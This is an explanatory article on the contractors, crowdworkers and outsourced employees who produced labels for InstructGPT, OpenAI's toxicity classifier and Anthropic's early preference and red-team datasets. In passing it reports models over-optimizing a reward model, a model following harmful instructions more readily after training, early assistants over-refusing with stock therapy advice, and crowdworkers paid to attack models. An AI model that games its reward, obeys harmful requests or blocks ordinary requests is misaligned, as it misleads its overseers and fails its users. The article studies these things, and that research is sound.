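# Crowd and Outsourced Labor in Early RLHF: From InstructGPT to Content Labeling in Kenya

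## How human labels enter a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's recorded judgments to predict which outputs they would prefer, then trains an AI model to produce such outputs. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, a model that carries out requests. The judgments came from labelers, people paid by a developer or its suppliers to write, rank, rate or classify text. The best-documented labels from 2020 to 2022 came from a few dozen contractors, a pool of workers on online platforms and a team of outsourced employees in Nairobi.

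A language model needs human labels because its initial training has a different goal from doing what a user asks. Its developer first trains it on a huge body of internet text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, traced large models' made-up facts, toxic text and failures to follow instructions to this difference in goals.

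### One prompt, three steps

One example prompt in that paper is "Write a story about a wise frog". In the first step of RLHF, a labeler reads the prompt, works out what its author probably wanted, and writes the story, which is called a demonstration. OpenAI's researchers collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 further to imitate them. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. For the first version, the labelers had to write prompts too, because GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions.

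*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation penalizes a harmless choice of synonym in the same way as an invented fact, and pushes the model toward weak demonstrations as well as good ones. So in the second step, the model generates between four and nine frog stories, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. Each pair in the ranking counts as one preference comparison, so four stories yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six.

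Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried having labelers score text out of ten but gave it up. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing model.

The researchers then train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For one comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small is

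$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the story the labeler preferred, *y_l* the other story, and *r* the reward model's score. The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that a labeler would pick the preferred story. If both stories score the same, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred story leads by two points, the prediction rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training averages the loss over all comparisons and adjusts the scores to reproduce the labelers' choices as often as possible. Because the loss depends only on the gap between scores, it doesn't set a zero point, so the InstructGPT team shifted the scale to make the labelers' own demonstrations score zero on average.

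In the third step, the model receives a new prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the reward model was trained on at most 60,000 labeled samples, and the training that followed used two million generated answers, more than thirty for every label. A habit of judgment that the labelers shared would affect the scores of all those answers.

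The reward model is also only an approximation, and training can push too hard against it. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarizing models against one reward model with increasing force and asking labelers to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With more of it the labelers' approval fell while the predicted approval did not, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty from the score:

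$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the answer *y* is under the model in training, π, and under the model after the first step, π₀. Answers that the earlier model would almost never have produced receive a larger penalty, and β scales the penalty. This keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that labelers judged.

### Toxicity labels are a different thing

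Outside these three steps, developers also buy labels to train toxicity classifiers, which are models that detect sexual, hateful or violent content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers built one. Annotators read passages and marked which categories each one fell under. The top-level categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and some were subdivided by severity. The finished classifier estimates the probability that a new passage belongs in each category. Developers can run it on what users type and what the assistant answers, and can also use it to remove offending text from a dataset before training another model.

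Labelers working on toxicity apply written rules instead of comparing texts. Markov and colleagues gave "I will kill you" as an example of a sentence that their rules class as violence, though a reader might find nothing wrong with it in fiction. If a heron says it to a wise frog in a story, a labeler ranking stories could well put that story first because it has some tension, while a toxicity labeler would mark the line as violent. Both would have done their jobs correctly, because the labeler ranking stories is asked for an opinion within broad guidelines. The researchers at OpenAI kept revising the toxicity rules in regular sessions about borderline cases to leave less room for opinion.

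The two jobs also expose people to different material. Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. Because a classifier would learn little from a random sample, they sent annotators more of the passages that the current version had scored as likely to be harmful or had classified with low confidence. In their experiment, about 40% of the passages chosen this way fell under at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. This method produced a far better classifier, but it also meant that labelers read roughly twelve times as much of the text the classifier was meant to filter out.

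Press coverage often conflates the two kinds of labeling. Perrigo (2023), whose investigation for TIME made the Nairobi work public, described it accurately: employees of the outsourcing firm Sama labeled passages for a detector, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT to filter its output and which could also help clean training data. OpenAI confirmed both uses. A few months later, Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, described the story as one about "workers training ChatGPT to recognize toxic content", although the same article explains demonstrations and rankings clearly. Read literally, that phrase implies that the Nairobi employees helped shape ChatGPT's manner and opinions. Perrigo describes them classifying text and never mentions them ranking a chatbot's answers. Their labels affected what the filter blocked and what later training sets left out.

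InstructGPT's labelers also considered toxic or biased language when they judged answers, and they ticked boxes to flag sexual or violent content. The researchers used those flags to evaluate the model. Labels on the same subject can therefore be of different kinds, depending on what they trained.

### Contractors, crowdworkers and outsourced employees

The people who do this work go by several overlapping names. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of the data annotation business, lists "annotators", "raters", "microworkers" and "online freelancers" among them. For judging pay, quality or harm, it is more useful to know who hired a labeler, who gave the instructions, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

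Contractors work on a particular project and deal with the researchers regularly. They may be hired through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, or through a vendor such as Scale AI, which sells labeled data. But the researchers write the instructions, decide who stays on, and can answer questions about confusing prompts. The roughly forty labelers for InstructGPT worked this way. The developer closely controls the work, usually without taking on the duties of an employer.

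Crowdworkers pick up tasks from platforms, the best known of which is Amazon Mechanical Turk. Whoever posts a task writes the instructions and may never communicate with the workers. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers come to the job through such platforms, where they count as independent "work providers". *Discipline and Label* reports that this leads to few permanent jobs, fewer health or retirement benefits, and little chance of forming a union. If a task turns out to be underpaid or upsetting, it is hard to identify anyone other than the worker who has to deal with the problem.

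An outsourced employee has a boss and usually an office. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of annotators in full-time office jobs, treats this work as considerably different from labeling on a platform. The AI developer pays the outsourcing firm, which pays the employee and passes on the developer's instructions through its managers. The formal line of responsibility is clear, and a client can cite it, as OpenAI did when it told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for its employees' pay and mental health provision. However, the arrangement depends on the firm's stability. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets.

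Some cases fit more than one group. Dzieza places Scale AI between the outsourcing offices and the open platforms because anyone may sign up but must then pass exams and accept monitoring. Many people on Remotasks, its site for workers, did not know that Scale owned it or which developer would use their labels. Upwork can supply a crowdworker for an afternoon or a contractor for a year.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193, which applies to platform workers whatever their legal employment status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* notes that the convention covers data work. It binds only states that ratify it, and it was adopted years after the labeling for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

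### Why OpenAI moved closer to its labelers

OpenAI's close contact with contractors grew out of an earlier project that had gone partly wrong. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the choices of freelancers reached through Scale AI. The researchers sent requests to Scale's software and got the freelancers' selections back. The freelancers learned the task from a short list of instructions and some 50 to 100 examples that the researchers had labeled.

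This worked well for simple questions of style. Labelers saw a book excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After only 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

For summarization, the team collected 60,000 labels for each of two sources, posts from the discussion site Reddit and news articles. The resulting models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% in the news summaries. Labelers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time. Summaries made by simply copying the first three sentences of the text did even better, beating the trained model's by 55% to 45%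 on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why labelers preferred copied text. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked thirty summaries from each source, the copying models made only supported statements in 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for models that had learned from human-written summaries. Under this explanation, the labelers followed their instructions, which were at fault. But it does not explain why they also preferred copied text to good human summaries. The second explanation is that checking for copying is quick, so labelers who mostly check for that can work faster. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had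 in mind.

The researchers had also been poorly placed to notice careless labeling, because the model kept training while the labels came in. A careless worker's choices could already have affected the model by the time anyone spotted them. In one run, a programming error reversed the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt training, as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory.

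Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, set out to fix this a year later. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches, which left time to check the work. They also kept what they called a "hands-on relationship with labelers". Before writing instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. They gave new labelers paid training that showed, for some examples, which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and they dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour, regardless of the number of comparisons, so labelers had no financial reason to rush. The team built its own website for the task instead of using a crowdwork platform, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disputed cases on video calls.

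On a subset of comparisons, the labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the labelers' feedback beat the human-written Reddit summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

It is hard to tell how much of that came from the better relationship, because a lot changed at once. The 2020 models were larger, and they had learned from human-written summaries before the feedback training began. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that training in this order cut copying sharply, to 6% of sentences on Reddit posts, even with the old labels. The 2020 work took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

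Close supervision of labelers also determines whose idea of quality the model learns. Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to agree with the researchers, which they thought defensible for summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote that where people might disagree about the right behavior, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and developers should hire labelers from the groups the technology affects. The InstructGPT project used the same close supervision for all kinds of requests, including some on controversial subjects.

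## The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about forty contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write and judge answers. Its earlier summarization project had dealt with one kind of text, but these contractors had to handle whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models, such as requests for rap lyrics, cover letters or career advice, and occasionally political, sexual or violent content. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test to find labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and could recognize potentially harmful answers.

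Some of the contractors OpenAI chose for InstructGPT had probably worked for the company before. The researchers on InstructGPT and on an earlier OpenAI project thanked their labelers by name, and six names appear on both lists.

### The screening test

The test began with sensitive text, which the researchers defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political passages. Candidates read a set of prompts and model outputs and flagged those they considered sensitive. The researchers had labeled the same set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.

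Candidates also ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings. For the third criterion, candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that required some nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's grades.

The fourth criterion was a question: "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive material about many groups, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire contractors by demographic group, so they asked candidates what they felt able to judge. The question measured candidates' confidence, and the researchers had no way to check the answers.

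The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results, since the fourth criterion produced no score.

For rankings, 75% was a demanding standard. A candidate who ranked at random would agree with the researchers on about half of all pairs, and the researchers on the summarization project had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The 75% figure is harder to interpret for flagging. If a quarter of the test items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%. The paper doesn't give the share of sensitive items or the number of candidates who took the test.

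Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive material, although labelers later found it in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. The emphasis is defensible, because a bad judgment about a violent or hateful request can do more damage than one about a cover letter. But the test did not measure knowledge of subjects such as medicine or law. On the three scored criteria, candidates did well by agreeing with the researchers.

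### Writing and ranking

The labelers first wrote the instructions that GPT-3's customers had not supplied. Some could be tasks of any kind, as long as the collection was varied. Others were an instruction followed by several worked examples, and a third group matched uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, dates the release of an early version to January 2021. That version was trained only on demonstrations, and its users supplied most of the later prompts.

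This sequence explains why labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set for demonstrations, even though customers wrote most of the prompts in the project as a whole. The total of about 13,000 also overstates how much labelers wrote. For example, if a labeler wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and added five tweets, each marked positive or negative, the researchers could make five training examples, each showing four tweets with their answers and leaving the model to label the fifth.

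Many demonstrations were therefore short. The median length was 18 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, for prompts written by labelers, and 39 tokens for prompts from customers, which included more requests for original writing.

Ranking answers was the larger job. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, four fifths of them from customers, and the researchers set aside another 17,887 to check the model's predictions. For each prompt, a labeler read four to nine answers, rated the overall quality of each from 1 to 7, and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it made up facts, gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The researchers dropped an earlier question about whether the answer was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. The labeler then ranked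 all the answers, with ties for those of similar quality.

If a labeler ranks *K* answers, each can be paired with *K* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of comparisons is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four answers produced 6 comparisons and ranking nine produced 36, so the training set held between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded.

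These comparisons weren't independent. If a labeler misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last, all eight comparisons involving that answer are wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular answers too closely and predicting new choices less well. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging the loss over them, so that a prompt with nine answers counted for no more than a prompt with four. The 33,000 rankings are a more realistic measure of how much human judgment went into the reward model than the million comparisons.

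For most comparisons, OpenAI paid only one contractor to judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues gave cost as the reason and listed using more labelers among the ways they could have improved the data. If several people had ranked the same answers, the researchers could have seen which requests divided the team. With only one person's judgment, they couldn't tell from the data whether a choice was a mistake, a personal taste or a widely shared preference.

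The contractors also sorted prompts by type. They classified 46% of the reward model prompts as requests for a piece of writing, 12% as open questions and 11% as requests for ideas. They also removed personal information from prompts before OpenAI added the prompts to the training set.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Divided equally among forty people, that is 500 hours each, or about twelve and a half weeks of full-time work. Even if labelers had spent all of that time on rankings, they would have had an average of about 23 minutes for each of the 51,000 prompts in the reward model's training and validation sets. In that time, a labeler had to work out what the prompt's writer wanted, read up to nine responses, answer questions about each and rank them.

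### Helpfulness first, then truthfulness and harmlessness

New labelers went through training, received detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI also mentions direct feedback on particular examples and informal conversations. The instructions changed during the project as the researchers rewrote confusing passages, altered the list of questions about each answer, and revised their view of what they wanted to measure. Early and late labels therefore don't all follow the same rules.

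The instructions for the final evaluations told labelers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary doesn't add details that are missing from the original. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should correct the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer treats people with respect, gives no bad real-world advice, and contains no sexual or violent material that the user didn't request.

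Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asked for a convincing fake testimonial, for example, the most helpful answer would be the most deceptive. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they described as "what we really care about". The same labeler could therefore properly rank the fake testimonial at the top in training and near the bottom in evaluation.

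Ouyang and colleagues explained that any other order of priorities in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. If harmlessness comes first, the model has to refuse some requests, and somebody has to decide which. The right decision depends on the customer, since a company building a toxicity classifier may have good reason to ask for toxic sentences and a homework service does not. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests.

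Under the evaluation instructions, labelers could still prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful, unless the request concerned a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, labelers were to prefer the one less likely to harm the end user, or call it a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested imagining which answer one would rather receive from a customer assistant, which left a good deal to the labeler's own taste.

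The order of priorities used in training may have had a measurable effect. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to complete sentences using the most biased and offensive language possible, then scored the results from 0 to 1 with an automatic toxicity detector. GPT-3 averaged 0.29 and InstructGPT 0.40. A model that had learned only from demonstrations averaged 0.26, so the increase appeared after training on the labelers' rankings. This is consistent with labelers having rewarded obedience, but the team did not test that directly by training a second reward model on rankings that put harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues called the tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. InstructGPT also followed requests for respectful language, producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted this way.

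### What nineteen labelers reported

The researchers sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves and the work, and nineteen people answered. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers choose values and data for their models, found that OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4 and follow-up work. It also misreports two of the survey's figures, describing the labelers as based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). Those are the shares who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and their nationality as American, not the shares who lived in each place.

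The percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The published list of ethnicities has no entry for South Asians, so some of the ten people who chose "Southeast Asian" were probably Bangladeshi or Indian. Fourteen of the nineteen respondents were under 35, and one was over 54. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and none had a doctorate. The respondents included almost equal numbers of men and women.

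Their opinions of the work were favorable. Converted from percentages into people, the answers were as follows; nobody chose "strongly disagree" for any statement.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made the task clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
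| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, glad to have done it | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen of the nineteen contractors who answered the survey (89%) thought the pay was fair. About twenty-one others didn't answer. The share for the whole team would be 43% if all of them thought the pay was unfair and 95% if all of them thought it was fair, and the survey alone can't narrow that range.

How much the result shows depends largely on why the others didn't reply. It would be quite informative if the nineteen respondents were effectively a random selection. If four of the forty contractors thought their pay unfair, for example, the chance that a random nineteen would include none of them is only about 7%. But people don't answer voluntary surveys at random. Contented workers may be more willing to do their employer a favor, while unhappy ones may welcome a chance to complain anonymously.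 Anyone who had left the project in frustration would have had little reason to take part.

Anonymity should have made honest answers easier, but the form asked for nationality, age and education as well as an opinion of the pay. The only Uruguayan on a team of forty might well have wondered how anonymous the answers were. Respondents also still depended on OpenAI for work, or might have hoped for more of it.

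The survey shows that a substantial number of the contractors liked the job, understood it and considered the pay fair. It cannot show what a typical contractor thought. Outsiders also can't judge the pay for themselves, because Ouyang and colleagues left the hourly wage out of the paper.

The acknowledgments in the InstructGPT paper thank the labelers, "without whom this work would not have been possible", and list forty names, one of them printed twice.

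### What the labels achieved

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. Both models had 175 billion parameters, so the difference came from the additional training. Labelers even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

The comparison could have been biased against GPT-3, because the test prompts came from customers who were writing for an early InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results hardly changed. They also tried adding introductory text before each prompt to show GPT-3 how to follow instructions. Two researchers spent an hour each competing to write this text, and the team chose the winner by its reward model score. GPT-3 did better with the added text, but labelers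 still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

A more serious concern is that the contractors who produced the training data also did most of the judging. A model trained on the preferences of forty people should do well when those same people evaluate it. The researchers also recruited labelers who had not contributed to the training, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The change of priorities also makes the 85% somewhat more convincing, since the judges applied a stricter standard than the one the model had learned from. It is unclear how much stricter, because on many ordinary requests the most helpful answer is also truthful and harmless.

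Another experiment better shows the value of the contractors' labels. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, both large collections of existing academic datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples for each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The contractors' labels were far fewer, but they better matched the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. Academic datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and answering factual questions. Those made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

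Adding the rankings helped considerably. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations in 73% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

Training the largest InstructGPT model on demonstrations and then with the reward model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' purposes, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model.

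In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers of its language models, using updated versions trained on the same human feedback. That August, OpenAI reported that customers, too, preferred the new models on average. But some customers found their answers much less creative than the original models' answers. OpenAI had not noticed this problem when it ran InstructGPT on public benchmarks.

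### Why the team stayed small

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who do the task full-time. Close communication mattered because the instructions were long and kept changing, and many decisions depended on judgment that a written rule could not fully capture. The researchers could answer a question in the chat room and settle a point for all forty people in an afternoon. With several thousand occasional workers, they would have had to rely much more on the written instructions.

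OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that forty mostly English-speaking contractors could not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. A small team also gives each member's habits more weight, and the work may not be evenly divided. The InstructGPT paper doesn't report how many labels each person produced, but the division was uneven in another OpenAI project from the same period. *WebGPT* (2021) describes that project, which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. It used ten contractors from Upwork and forty-six from Surge AI, another supplier of labeled data. Five of the fifty-six provided about half of the data.

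## Anthropic's early crowd preference data

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, collected its first large set of preference comparisons mainly from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It vetted the workers lightly, gave them no firm definition of a harmful answer, and let them talk to the model about almost anything. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company gathered the comparisons and trained an assistant on them. Anthropic published nearly all of the data.

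### Two replies at every turn

Crowdworkers typed messages into a chat window and received two replies to each. They picked one using a row of buttons that also recorded how strongly they preferred it, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers discarded comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

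Anthropic's workers wrote their own requests, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had mostly ranked answers to other people's. The workers' interests therefore influenced what the model was trained on as well as what counted as a good reply. To train the assistant against the reward model, the researchers took 137,000 prompts from the workers' conversations and had a language model write another 369,000 after showing it about ten good human-written examples.

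The workers did two tasks. For helpfulness, they asked the model for advice or help with any task that involved only text, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, which AI developers call red teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then reversed those choices for training, so the reply the worker had rejected counted as preferred. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful replies but pick the less harmful one, and some found this confusing and made mistakes.

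Picking the worse reply was easier to understand, but each harmlessness conversation then continued from the more harmful one, so after the first turn the data had few examples of a good way to handle a harmful request. Some early assistants learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply.

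The comparisons came in three batches, almost all with replies from models of 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with a reward model selecting the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
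| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the data. The public version has roughly 160,000 comparisons because Anthropic released harmlessness data only from the starting model.

### Vetting workers by their writing

OpenAI had screened InstructGPT's labelers largely by whether they agreed with its researchers, which Anthropic deliberately avoided doing. Bai and colleagues wanted to test whether their training methods worked without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let workers interpret those terms. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much value for the money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

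The researchers decided whom to keep by reading samples of the workers' conversations and looking for sophistication and variety. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its replies. The workers' writing was also much easier to check than their judgments.

Comparing workers' labels with researchers' own, as OpenAI had done, works poorly when every worker is having a different conversation. Anthropic's researchers tried having workers review one another's choices, but people who discussed difficult subjects often got low agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. The researchers also considered using workers' performance as reviewers to estimate the quality of their conversations, but these estimates did not match the researchers' own spot-checks.

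That mismatch casts some doubt on the guess that good writers are good judges, since the people who wrote the best conversations should then also have done well as reviewers. The review scores may have been too noisy to reveal a connection, but the researchers had no other direct evidence for it. When they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

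Workers had more freedom in judging harm than helpfulness. The helpfulness task linked to detailed instructions, which told workers to reward the kind of help a friend or an expert would give and to penalize invented facts, nonexistent websites and pointless questions. In an example about a dog and a cat, the instructions criticized a reply with made-up statistics and another in which the assistant claimed to have a son who was good with animals. They approved of a reply that recommended introducing the pets slowly and seeing a professional if there were serious problems.

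The harmlessness task had some suggested topics but no definition of harm. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their regular workers a message with further ideas, including that they could treat a factual mistake about something important as harmful. Workers who did not receive the message had no particular reason to treat such mistakes that way, so the labels may reflect different standards even where everyone followed instructions.

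### Who the twenty workers were

Bai and colleagues report that about twenty people produced roughly 80% of the data. This figure probably does not describe the finished dataset, because it appears in their account of recruiting on Mechanical Turk, before they mention hiring on Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, they first invited US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, because spot-checks had shown that data from its general and international workers was considerably worse. They then evaluated only the twenty or so workers who had done the most. They put the good ones on a list of "select" workers and banned a small number whose data was very poor.

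The select group eventually had around thirty members, about half from each platform, and regularly received high-priority tasks. The other Mechanical Turk workers worked less regularly, mainly on the harmlessness task. It is therefore likely that around thirty people supplied most of the helpfulness comparisons and a larger group supplied the harmlessness comparisons.

Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the dataset. Even within the select group, which had similar numbers of workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, they usually made 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons because they chose to do more work. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues' hourly-paid labelers, they were paid by the task, which rewarded short conversations and gave them a reason to rush. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, and the researchers found it easier to get very good conversations there.

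In other respects, Anthropic treated the select workers more like contractors than like an anonymous crowd. They talked with the researchers daily in a shared Slack channel, where they reported bugs and discussed difficult cases. When they pointed out that one kind of model took longer to reply, Anthropic raised the pay for that task. It often paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who lost time to technical problems.

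Outsiders can't check how the work was divided, because the preference files Anthropic published don't identify the workers. Each entry is only a pair of texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

### Retraining on fresh data every week

In the final phase of the project, which lasted about five weeks, the researchers retrained the assistant roughly once a week. Each time, crowdworkers compared replies from the latest assistant, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and used it to train a better assistant. They ran several versions of the assistant at once to keep the replies varied.

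The reason was that the reward model became less reliable for high-scoring replies, probably because it had been trained on too few of them. A better assistant writes more such replies, and workers' choices between them train the reward model to distinguish very good replies from fairly good ones.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on the first two batches. But it had also been trained on about 20% more data and with improved settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness. They used identical settings to train one assistant on the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on all three batches.

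This rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations, but not changes in the workforce. Bai and colleagues warned that the workforce had changed during the project and had probably improved. The first assistant's comparisons all came from the beginning, while two thirds of the second's came from later, when the researchers had had more time to find good workers and the workers had more practice. Some of the gain could therefore have come from better labeling rather than from better replies to label. Experience may also have had a drawback, since the researchers discouraged repetition and long-serving workers may have drifted toward obscure subjects.

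Some evidence suggests that the replies themselves mattered. The final reward model predicted workers' choices correctly 74% of the time on the first batch, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. This fall suggests that the later replies were closer in quality and harder to choose between, since greater consistency among workers alone would probably have raised the model's accuracy. To measure each factor's contribution, the researchers would have needed the same people to label replies from the old and new models during the same weeks.

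### Paying people to attack a model

The harmlessness comparisons came from a larger project in which Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack several models and studied how well the models resisted. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the project in unusual detail. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, made 38,961 attack attempts. About fifty workers made roughly 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each.

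Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The researchers found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19 or more. California's minimum wage in 2022 was $15. Ganguli and colleagues described this pay as "at or above" the minimum, while Bai and colleagues wrote that they had tried to pay everyone significantly above it. Both descriptions depend on a worker's speed, since someone who spent forty minutes on a $7.50 set would have earned $11.25 an hour. Upwork workers received $20 an hour regardless of speed.

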